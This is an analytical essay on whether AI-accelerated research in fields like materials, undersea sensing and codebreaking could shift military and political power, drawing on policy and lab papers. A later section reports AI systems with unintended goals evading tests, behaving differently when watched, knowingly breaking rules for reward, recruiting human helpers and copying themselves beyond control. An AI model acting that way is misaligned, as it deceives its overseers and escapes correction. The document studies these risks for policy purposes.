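# Whether AI-accelerated research outside AI could shift security and power balances, and how it would show

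## The question and the terms it needs

AI-accelerated research is scientific or technical work that advances faster because AI systems do part of it. Most public discussion of it concerns medicine and economic growth, but a smaller discussion among AI companies, security officials and academics is about power. A state that has better batteries, sensors or weapons years before its rivals may be able to coerce them, or to stop fearing them, and faster research could make such leads longer or more frequent. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary risk framework of the company that makes the Claude models, is based on this worry. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

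The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and political capacity among states, or among groups within one state. AI research makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Research outside AI is research on subjects other than AI systems, such as energy, materials, biology, mathematics or weapons. The same model can do both kinds, for example by writing training code for its successor and then proposing a new battery electrolyte.

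### Automation, acceleration and uplift

Automation means that AI does research tasks that people used to do, and full automation means that the work needs no human researchers. Acceleration means that a field progresses faster than its earlier trend, whether people or AI do the work. Much writing on AI and science conflates automation with acceleration.

A chemistry project from late 2026 shows how far apart they can be. Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one asked AI systems, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to pick a promising direction in organic synthesis and pursue it. The systems chose a way of forming carbon–carbon bonds by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. They planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and an automated laboratory ran them, Inc. Russia reported in December. Most of the reactions gave unsatisfactory results at first. Chemists noticed that some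 starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. The whole project took 31 days.

If a chemist had needed a full week to draw up the same plan, the project would have taken about 38 days instead of 31. On that assumption, automating nearly all of the planning sped up the project by less than a quarter. Organic chemistry as a field may not have sped up at all, since nobody has yet shown that the method works at industrial scale.

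If a step takes up a fraction $f$ of any project's duration, and software makes that step $s$ times faster, the whole project goes $1/((1-f)+f/s)$ times faster. If the step takes half the project's time, even an infinite $s$ only doubles the project's speed. A step that does not speed up, and so limits the whole project, is a bottleneck. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers a system that automates 99% of what scientific progress needs. It might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them and then fail to get regulatory clearance, or do everything a human could and still have to wait for the results. Because $f$ is a share of time, a system could take over 99 of a laboratory's 100 kinds of task and still leave the one that takes most of the time.

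Acceleration can also happen without automation. In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the first mRNA vaccine against Covid, which took nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. IFP credits Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that combined incentives for manufacturers, coordination across government and streamlined regulation. It does not mention AI in its explanation. So a sudden acceleration in a field is not, by itself, evidence of automation.

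Uplift is the measured difference between a person's or team's work with AI help and the same work without it. For example, a trial can measure uplift by giving half of its chemists an AI assistant and comparing the two halves. The result is useful and fairly easy to interpret, but it reveals little about progress across a whole field. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its policy that doubling the rate of progress means getting two years' worth of progress in one, and that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily achieve this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give two reasons why extra effort brings diminishing returns. Researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way ("stepping on toes"), and the more a field has already found, the more effort the next advance takes ("fishing out").

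### From an idea to a fielded capability

A discovery gives a state military power only after several further steps: experiment, prototype, production, fielding (putting the equipment in the hands of forces), and finally training and doctrine (a force's settled way of fighting). Submarine detection is a good example to follow through these steps because several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines for second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy has struck first. That capability lasts only as long as nobody can find the submarines.

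*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a possible way to find submarines. Sensors built from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, are very sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes. Today's superconductors need deep cooling, which makes these sensors awkward to deploy at sea. A material that worked at higher temperatures would ease that problem.

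The idea in this case is a new compound, and software can help most with finding it. Models can propose thousands of candidates, and simulation can rank them before any laboratory work. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes a faster version of the company's Universal Model for Atoms, which does this kind of screening for materials and medicines. Pruet and colleagues see promise in generative AI for finding high-temperature superconductors, but as of February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

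Next, somebody has to make the compound and measure it. Software can choose the most informative samples and robots can work through the night, but neither shortens a furnace cycle. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a machine can check a candidate answer at almost no cost, often as soon as it exists, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Materials science probably falls between the two.

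After a compound superconducts on a laboratory bench, engineers must still make it into a stable film or wire, build a magnetometer with it and test the instrument at sea. Software can help at this stage too. Pruet and colleagues mention a long-standing effort to use AI to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise and combine it with other kinds of signal. However, ships and weather limit how quickly sea trials can proceed.

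After that, software accounts for less of the work. Production needs raw materials, a plant and workers who can build to the required tolerances. Fielding means spreading enough sensors over enough ocean and keeping them powered and repaired. AI can improve the factory's layout or plan routes for the ships that lay the sensors, but the factory and ships are still needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect capable robots to loosen this constraint eventually, but they expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first ones.

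Training and doctrine come last. Crews have to learn which alarms to trust, and commanders have to decide how to use a detection. Many of the security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought a similar step, getting armed forces to adopt AI itself, would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

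In a scenario from the same paper, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. That describes the science, but sensors in the water would arrive with a smaller speed-up if the later steps in the chain still took as long as before. If, to use invented figures, idea and experiment took twelve years and everything afterwards took eighteen, tenfold faster research would cut the total from thirty years to a little over nineteen, a speed-up of about 1.6. A modest acceleration of the whole chain can still matter a great deal when the thing it threatens changes slowly. Submarines stay in service for decades and their owners cannot replace them quickly, so a state that had the sensors eleven years before its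 rivals expected would have a formidable lead.

In response to worries about bottlenecks, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so a standstill in medicine or particle physics would not prevent a century's worth of progress elsewhere. They add that abundant thinking could get more out of each experiment, and that simulations could replace some experiments. The argument from averages is sound for technology as a whole, but it does not apply to a single weapon or sensor, because the steps in developing one happen in sequence and a delay at any step delays the result.

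Some technologies have a much shorter chain. Pruet and colleagues list cryptanalysis (codebreaking) among the possible disruptions. If a new method runs on existing computers, little separates the idea from the capability, because it needs no factory or sea trial and only a few people need training. IFP suggests looking for three properties when guessing where AI will speed up work first: knowledge in a form that AI can process, solutions that are quick to verify, and results that are quick to deploy. Codebreaking has all three to a greater degree than submarine detection.

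### Speed, power and warning

Can AI speed up research outside AI? Would such a speed-up shift power? Would anyone see it in time to respond? People often argue about these as one question, but answering one does not settle the others.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, experimental methods would in some ways have needed millions of researcher-years for the same task. This is one of the clearest cases of AI speeding up research, at least for one task within biology. But DeepMind made the predictions public, and it is hard to name a state that gained power relative to another because of them. Whether faster research shifts power depends on who gets the results, how long they keep them to themselves, and who can take them through the remaining steps to practical use.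 Even wide diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others, might change the balance of power. Neil Thompson, whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought that innovations appearing very fast all over the world would do so.

Whether rivals would get any warning is a separate question. Large scientific efforts have so far needed many people and a lot of money, and Pruet and colleagues point out that this made them partly visible to rivals, which helped stability. They list as a key unknown whether AI will make significant discoveries inside a datacentre, where outsiders could observe little. Even without AI, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before academics published it. What counts as "in time" also varies with the technology. Rivals would see the factories and ships needed for a new sensor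 network, possibly years before it worked, but they might see no sign of a codebreaking method until somebody used it.

AI research may be the first field that AI automates. Some expect this to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research dramatically speed up AI progress, with other sciences following.

### Where the idea came from

The present form of the argument goes back to August 2021, when Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He meant any AI system, or collection of systems, that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He reasoned that computers already contributed to innovation, but the number of human minds still limited it. Software that could do the whole job could copy itself, and the copies could find cheaper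 ways to make more copies. He wanted a concept narrower than artificial general intelligence, with fewer unwanted associations. The argument concerned power from the start, since he listed devastating bioweapons and robot armies among the possible products. His caveat about the missing 1% followed in October 2021. He conceded that he had not shown how such extreme automation would come about, but thought that a few activities might suffice, namely making better computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots, plus space probes.

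In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the idea to biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI, which he pictured as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He based the estimate on his view that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living systems, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a few gifted people make most of these discoveries. He also thought many of them could have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. He therefore expected more intelligence to raise the rate of discovery, by his guess at least tenfold. He was very sceptical of a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries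 depend on earlier ones and experiments have delays that more intelligence cannot remove. The estimate is a guess by an informed person with a commercial interest in the subject, and he wrote that the essay's predictions as a whole "could very easily be wrong".

MacAskill and Moorhouse extended the claim to technology in general in March 2025. They argued that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows several hundred times faster. Once the two are similar in size, they expect the combined total to grow fast enough that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. To illustrate this, they imagined the last hundred years happening ten times faster. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. They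 worry that human deliberation would not speed up along with technology.

By 2026 the focus had shifted to security. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that the same country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Not everyone accepts that AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's stated goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science down by getting good predictions out of wrong theories, which would keep those theories in use for longer.

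### AI systems at the end of 2026

The strongest public models now do substantial research work where a computer can do or check most of it. *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), from the Dutch technology outlet IO+, reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of them open for 56 years, and that software verified each proof. It also reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists' reactions ranged from specific objections to calling it a "publicity stunt". OpenAI calls the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best in the world for scientists. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI bases this claim on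 the model's scores in two tests, one of which has models interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In physical laboratories, AI systems can now choose a research direction, plan hundreds of experiments and have robots run them, though in the Molecule.one project human chemists had to find out why most of the first reactions had failed.

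## Strategic arguments: how faster research could change who holds power

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives three reasons to worry about automated research. Very fast progress in some technologies could change who holds power, between nations and within them. AI systems that had developed dangerous goals could use new technology against people. Automated AI research could also speed up AI so much that many other risks would arrive at once. As an example of the first concern, the report describes a hypothetical authoritarian regime that gains a self-reinforcing lead in AI, uses it to take the lead in science, and ends up with unexpected gains in its power to wage war and watch its citizens. Anthropic reached no consensus on how likely this is, but it considers effects of that size at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in the key fields.

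In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, drew up a comparable list of five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might create. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One state might suddenly acquire a decisive "wonder weapon", or the global balance of power might shift more broadly. Non-experts might become able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems might themselves threaten security, and relations between states might become less stable. The political scientist James Fearon quotes the list in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. He thinks wonder weapons and a wholesale shift of power are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and he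 worries more about dangerous weapons spreading to small groups.

Most of the dispute is about the steps that would lead to the outcomes on both lists. An outcome that requires several steps is no more likely than the least likely of them, so it makes sense to look for that step in each case.

### Finding every submarine

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can do to a weaker one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, as Fearon points out, yet its warheads make an invasion too dangerous even for the United States. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that even a very large lead in AI will not necessarily let one nuclear power dominate another, as long as nuclear deterrence holds. If AI undermines deterrence, they argued,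 the leading state would have an unmatched ability to threaten and coerce. They see three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate: destroy its whole arsenal in a single attack, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

The submarine scenario from Pruet and colleagues is relevant to whether an arsenal could be destroyed. In it, undersea sensing would reach by 2040 the level it would have reached in 2130 at the old pace. The paper's figures imply that the last Columbia-class submarine will leave service around 2080, so the science of 2040 would be fifty years ahead of anything that submarine should have faced. The navy could not easily respond by redesigning its weapons. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that work on the first submarine began in 2020 and should end in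 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

Generous and colleagues, writing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, defend the idea of such jumps with earlier cases. At the pace of 1994 to 2016, protein-structure prediction would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. FourCastNet, a neural-network weather model, ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that faster hardware alone would not have brought until around 2045. Software also predicted nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. All of these cases are calculations that learned from large bodies of data, but a method for finding submarines has to work in the sea. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so neither independently confirms the other.

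Even with working sensors spread across the ocean, the attacker must track every submarine continuously and destroy them all within minutes. It must do the same to the mobile launchers and silos on land. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds two requirements in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). The attacker must keep its victim from launching on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, and it must overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these requirements have protected deterrence only because meeting them all was too expensive. Winter-Levy thinks physics is a large part of the reason, and much of their disagreement follows from this difference.

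The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, Winter-Levy said, and seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic radiation, so radar is of little use below the surface. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Superconducting magnetometers would help less than one might expect, because a hull's magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times more sensitive detects a boat only about 2.2 times farther away and covers less than five times the area. A thousandfold improvement would extend the range tenfold, if natural magnetic noise did not drown out the signal first.

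AI would most plausibly help find submarines by combining many weak signals from sonar, magnetometers, underwater drones and satellites whose radar picks up the faint wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Pimpale would add lidar satellites, which measure depth with pulses of light and in clear weather can detect boats within 200 metres of the surface. Satellites give only temporary sightings, so he relies on drones to keep track of the boats. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work at scale, because it would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance, and many would have to operate where the other side could sabotage them. A submarine's owner could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy.

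The weakest step is destroying all of the submarines at once. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of knowing where each one is at the chosen moment. The chance of knowing where all ten are is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At 99% per submarine it rises to about 90%, and it takes 99.9% per submarine to reach 99%. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Fearon does not see how any AI could reliably estimate the odds for an attack that has thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be realistically tested. Lalwani asked whether a president would simply believe a system that reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

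Detection has improved suddenly before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. That is only partly reassuring, because a submarine that enters the fleet around 2040 would serve for much longer than 20 years. Most countermeasures take time, and Lalwani conceded that a fast take-off, in which AI abilities jump quickly, could really change the assessment. Some countermeasures need no new science, though. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

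On this evidence, a fully disarming strike looks unlikely even if sensing improves a great deal. It is easier to imagine a state that was sure its submarines would survive becoming only fairly sure.

### Missile defence and the price of a countermeasure

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to find every submarine, because it could shoot down the missiles that the surviving submarines fired. So far, missile defence has been too expensive to keep up with missile production. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor that stops it \$10 million, so the side with the missiles can always add more. He expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old price for each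 new missile.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support the reversal he describes, in which interceptors cost \$100,000. That would take a hundredfold cut, since a tenfold cut would only bring an interceptor down to \$1 million, level with the missile. The company accounts he cites suggest that even a tenfold cut would be hard. At the launch firms Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, so the saving would be two- or threefold. Pimpale rightly notes that the remainder includes engineers' wages and overpriced components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite where it is pointing, can cost over \$100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But a tenfold cut would require AI to remove between two-thirds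 and four-fifths of that remainder as well. A rich state might not need a favourable ratio, since it could outspend a poor one even if each interceptor cost more than the missile it stopped.

Even cheap interceptors might not stop retaliation, because the retaliating state can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its warheads by a route that missile defence does not cover. Fearon thinks a determined state would always find such a route. Worries about American missile defence appear to have already contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, could also help Russia get around those defences. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), experts do not expect Russia to lose its second-strike capability soon, even though the United States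 has deployed more defences and some Russian systems have deteriorated. The paper finds Burevestnik's effect on stability ambiguous. The missile could preserve Russia's ability to retaliate, but if Russia launched it early to keep it safe, other states might think an attack was coming.

The weak point in the missile-defence argument is its assumption that the rival's costs and methods won't change. If the rival's AI were only slightly worse than the leader's, the rival's missiles and decoys would get cheaper too.

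### New weapons

A research lead could also matter in war without cancelling anybody's nuclear deterrent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the boldest version of this idea, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents believe that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could easily neutralise its opponents and then keep its position permanently. They expect that AI would first automate AI research, making the lead impossible to close, and would then develop weapons. These might include huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable retaliation, and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

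Amadori and colleagues quote two influential statements of the view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic had weakened the Aztecs.

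Fearon objects that no sensible discussion of policy is possible if one may assume any ability the laws of physics allow. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and gives the example of viruses before modern medicine. Failing to imagine a threat is indeed no evidence of safety, but it also doesn't support any particular forecast, including the forecast that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence.

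More ordinary weapons are easier to assess. Pruet and colleagues list radar-absorbing coatings and denser batteries that let unmanned vehicles run longer. To shift the balance of power, such a discovery still has to be produced, fielded and trained with, and rivals then have to lack a counter for long enough to lose something. Fearon doubts that AI can speed up production and adoption much, because both depend on thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and withhold information. He also expects better sensors and targeting to favour the defender on land, because attackers have to cross open ground.

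The last step, in which the advantage outlasts the enemy's response, is the most likely to fail. But the advantage need not last long if a state is ready to use it. Fearon says Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he accepts that AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A brief lead most threatens states without nuclear weapons and territories that a nuclear power would not risk a nuclear war to defend.

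Power could also shift towards small groups. Fearon mainly worries that AGI would put biological or chemical weapons within reach of individuals, a few of whom would certainly try to use them. States have more reasons for restraint, such as the risk of retaliation and the danger to their own people. AI would also speed up research on defences, and Fearon hopes it would be equally good at designing vaccines and antidotes. Defenders would still be at a disadvantage, though, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed to a whole population.

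Which of these shifts happens may depend on how much the AI costs. If military breakthroughs require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, Pruet and colleagues expect only the United States and perhaps China to afford them, and other states could become militarily irrelevant. If breakthroughs require little computing, small groups could develop destabilising weapons.

### Searching for breakthroughs by the thousand

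A state could work on some problems without a factory, just by making many attempts. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption in common use. Each earns \$20,000 a month, and the team is very efficient, producing one promising idea a year. Generous and colleagues put the cost at perhaps a million dollars, although the salaries alone come to \$1.44 million. They estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each.

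If a human idea costs $c_h$ and works with probability $p_h$, and a machine's idea costs $c_m$ and works with probability $p_m$, then machine search is cheaper per success whenever

$$\frac{p_m}{p_h} > \frac{c_m}{c_h}.$$

With 30 cents against \$1.44 million, the right-hand side is about one in five million, so the machine's ideas could be almost five million times less likely to work than the team's and the search would still break even. Generous and colleagues call this "scientific strip-mining" and conclude that advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on computing and energy.

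The formula is sound, but $p_m$ may be zero. Nobody knows whether a fast factoring method for ordinary computers exists, and if none does, lowering the cost of each attempt won't help. A thousand ideas from one model may also all share the same blind spot, so they don't count as a thousand independent draws. Generous and colleagues report no trial run to support their cost estimate.

The example also depends on results being easy to check, which the paper states as a condition. Anyone can verify a factorisation by multiplying the factors together. Verifying an algorithm is harder, because a method that looks quick on a 60-digit number may be far too slow on the 600-digit numbers that protect real messages. The paper also includes new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. That is hard to accept, since the decisive check would be a trial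 at sea.

Finding the method is therefore the weakest step in the argument, and few steps follow it. A state that could secretly read its rivals' messages would gain immediately, and Pruet and colleagues add that forged messages could cause misunderstanding and escalation. The defender's best response is to run the same search first and replace any encryption it breaks, although that would not protect messages a rival had already recorded. Printed tables of random codes, known only to sender and receiver, are an older remedy for the most important traffic, and Fearon suggests that nuclear forces could combine them with strong encryption.

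Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. But they thought it reasonable to guess that adversaries were generating and testing tens of thousands of candidate breakthroughs a week, or soon would be. They offer no evidence for that guess, and they use it to argue for a large computing centre at the national laboratories, where they work.

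### Power within a state

Nuclear deterrence protects states from one another, but it doesn't protect citizens from their own government. Rulers have, however, needed the cooperation of soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government and informers to watch everyone else. Research that produced capable robots, better surveillance or more persuasive propaganda could make many of those people unnecessary. To take power this way, a small group would have to get such tools, keep them from everybody else, replace the people whose refusal could stop it, and then hold on to power.

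Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe such a group in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which Fearon cites. It could consist of the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officers. They would have an AI workforce loyal to them alone, perhaps secretly, and might also control armies of robots and drones. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Several of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared something similar. Their paper also raises the possibility, frightening for an opposition movement, that AI could approximate what people said in a closed meeting from other evidence, without any spy or leak.

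Much of this may not depend on faster science. A government can already watch its citizens with cameras, phone records and language models it can buy. Faster research would add most where people are still hard to replace, above all in the use of force. Replacing them there would take large numbers of robots, and therefore factories, which are hard to hide from other ministries, parliament or the army.

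The other weak step is keeping exclusive control. Courts, companies and rival officials may have their own AI and could use it to detect a plot. Amadori and colleagues think it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could even stay internally stable. Fearon expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, and he finds it fanciful that it could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. If he is right, an all-powerful regime is less likely, although a divided society may also be slower to resist a coup.

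### AI systems with dangerous aims

In the scenarios so far, somebody stays in control of the AI. Anthropic also considers systems that develop dangerous goals while they do much of the research in important fields. It writes that in the worst case, humanity could lose control of civilisation. This would take several failures in a row. Training would have to give a system aims its makers did not intend, and their tests would have to miss those aims. People would then have to let the system do research with little review, and it would have to gain access to the resulting technology and use it before anyone could stop it.

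There is some evidence for the early steps. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently because of it. They also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to get a reward. That is some way from a lasting plan to take power, but it shows that models may not follow the rules they are given. Experts disagree about whether people would notice a system with dangerous aims in time.

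In its discussion of sabotage, Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if AI systems cannot reliably do complex technical tasks and people review everything closely, but highly plausible if the systems routinely run significant technical work as senior staff do, with very little oversight. A company or state in a hurry has an obvious reason to review less.

The least certain step is turning a design into a physical capability. An AI system that had secretly worked out how to make a new weapon would still need a laboratory or factory, and today those need people. But it might persuade people to help. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could offer copies of itself, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose. Progress in robotics would also reduce the need for people, so faster research could help remove one of the main safeguards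 against its own misuse.

Generous and colleagues doubt that sanctions, lawsuits or even military force would deter a system that could copy itself and secure its own computing power. They recommend improving monitoring and setting up teams to prepare for an AI outside human control.

### Acting on fear

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, distinguishes what a technology can do from what leaders believe it can do. A government that fears a disarming strike may act first, even if no breakthrough has made such a strike possible.

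Suppose a lagging state thinks its rival will gain a decisive weapon with probability $p$, and that it would then suffer a loss $L$. It could attack the rival's AI programme at a cost $A$, which would lower the probability to $p'$. On a bare calculation of costs and benefits, it attacks if

$$(p - p')\,L > A.$$

Pruet and colleagues focus on $L$. If AI improves gradually, the lagging state loses less by waiting than by going to war. If a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, waiting may look worse than fighting. They add that a state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack pre-emptively, so a steady and visible pace of research would be stabilising.

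Sabotage attracts attention because it seems to make $A$ small. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disrupt the project, at first with cyberattacks and in the extreme by striking datacentres. Knowing this, each side would hold back. Pimpale also lists sabotage among a lagging state's options, but warns that it works only before the leader has trained its most capable systems.

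Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would resort to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so judge $p$ to be small. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, so $p'$ could stay close to $p$. China and the United States, the two leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons, which makes $A$ enormous for an open attack. The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that an attack could do lasting damage to a rival's programme, and some analysts think mutual sabotage would fail because the damage would not last. Still, Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis.

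Fear can do harm without any attack on AI. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI makes nuclear forces easier to find, every nuclear power has to assume that its own are less safe. Each then moves closer to hair-trigger alert and takes ambiguous warnings more seriously. This requires less technical progress than any other route considered here, and far less than a disarming strike. Better submarine detection could be enough even if it made nuclear forces only somewhat less safe, and so could a convincing rumour of it.

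Kreps and Brundage disagree in the RAND collection about what would calm such fears. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners, and that a state which believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but a state racing for military advantage has good reason to hide its progress.

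Governments could instead try to reassure one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores whether mechanisms built into AI chips could support a state's promise that its AI development will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Such a promise would be hard to verify from a distance, because the same model might be used to design both batteries and submarine detectors. Brundage thinks externally visible signals alone are unlikely to show whether a state is using its computing power for civilian or military work.

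## Economic models: how fast research and production could grow

In the submarine scenario from Pruet and colleagues, undersea sensing advances ten times faster than it used to. Growth economists have a standard equation for how much extra research such a jump would take:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the stock of knowledge, and the left-hand side is its percentage growth per year. Economists usually measure $A$ by what the knowledge achieves, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip. $S$ is the number of effective researchers, roughly research spending divided by the pay of a skilled worker, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$ represent MacAskill and Moorhouse's two kinds of diminishing returns, with $\lambda$ below 1 if there is "stepping on toes" and $\beta$ positive if there is "fishing out".

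*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated $\beta$ for the American economy and several narrower fields. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has slowed, so a unit of effort now yields about one forty-first as much growth as it did then. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

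| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Years for it to halve | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | no estimate |

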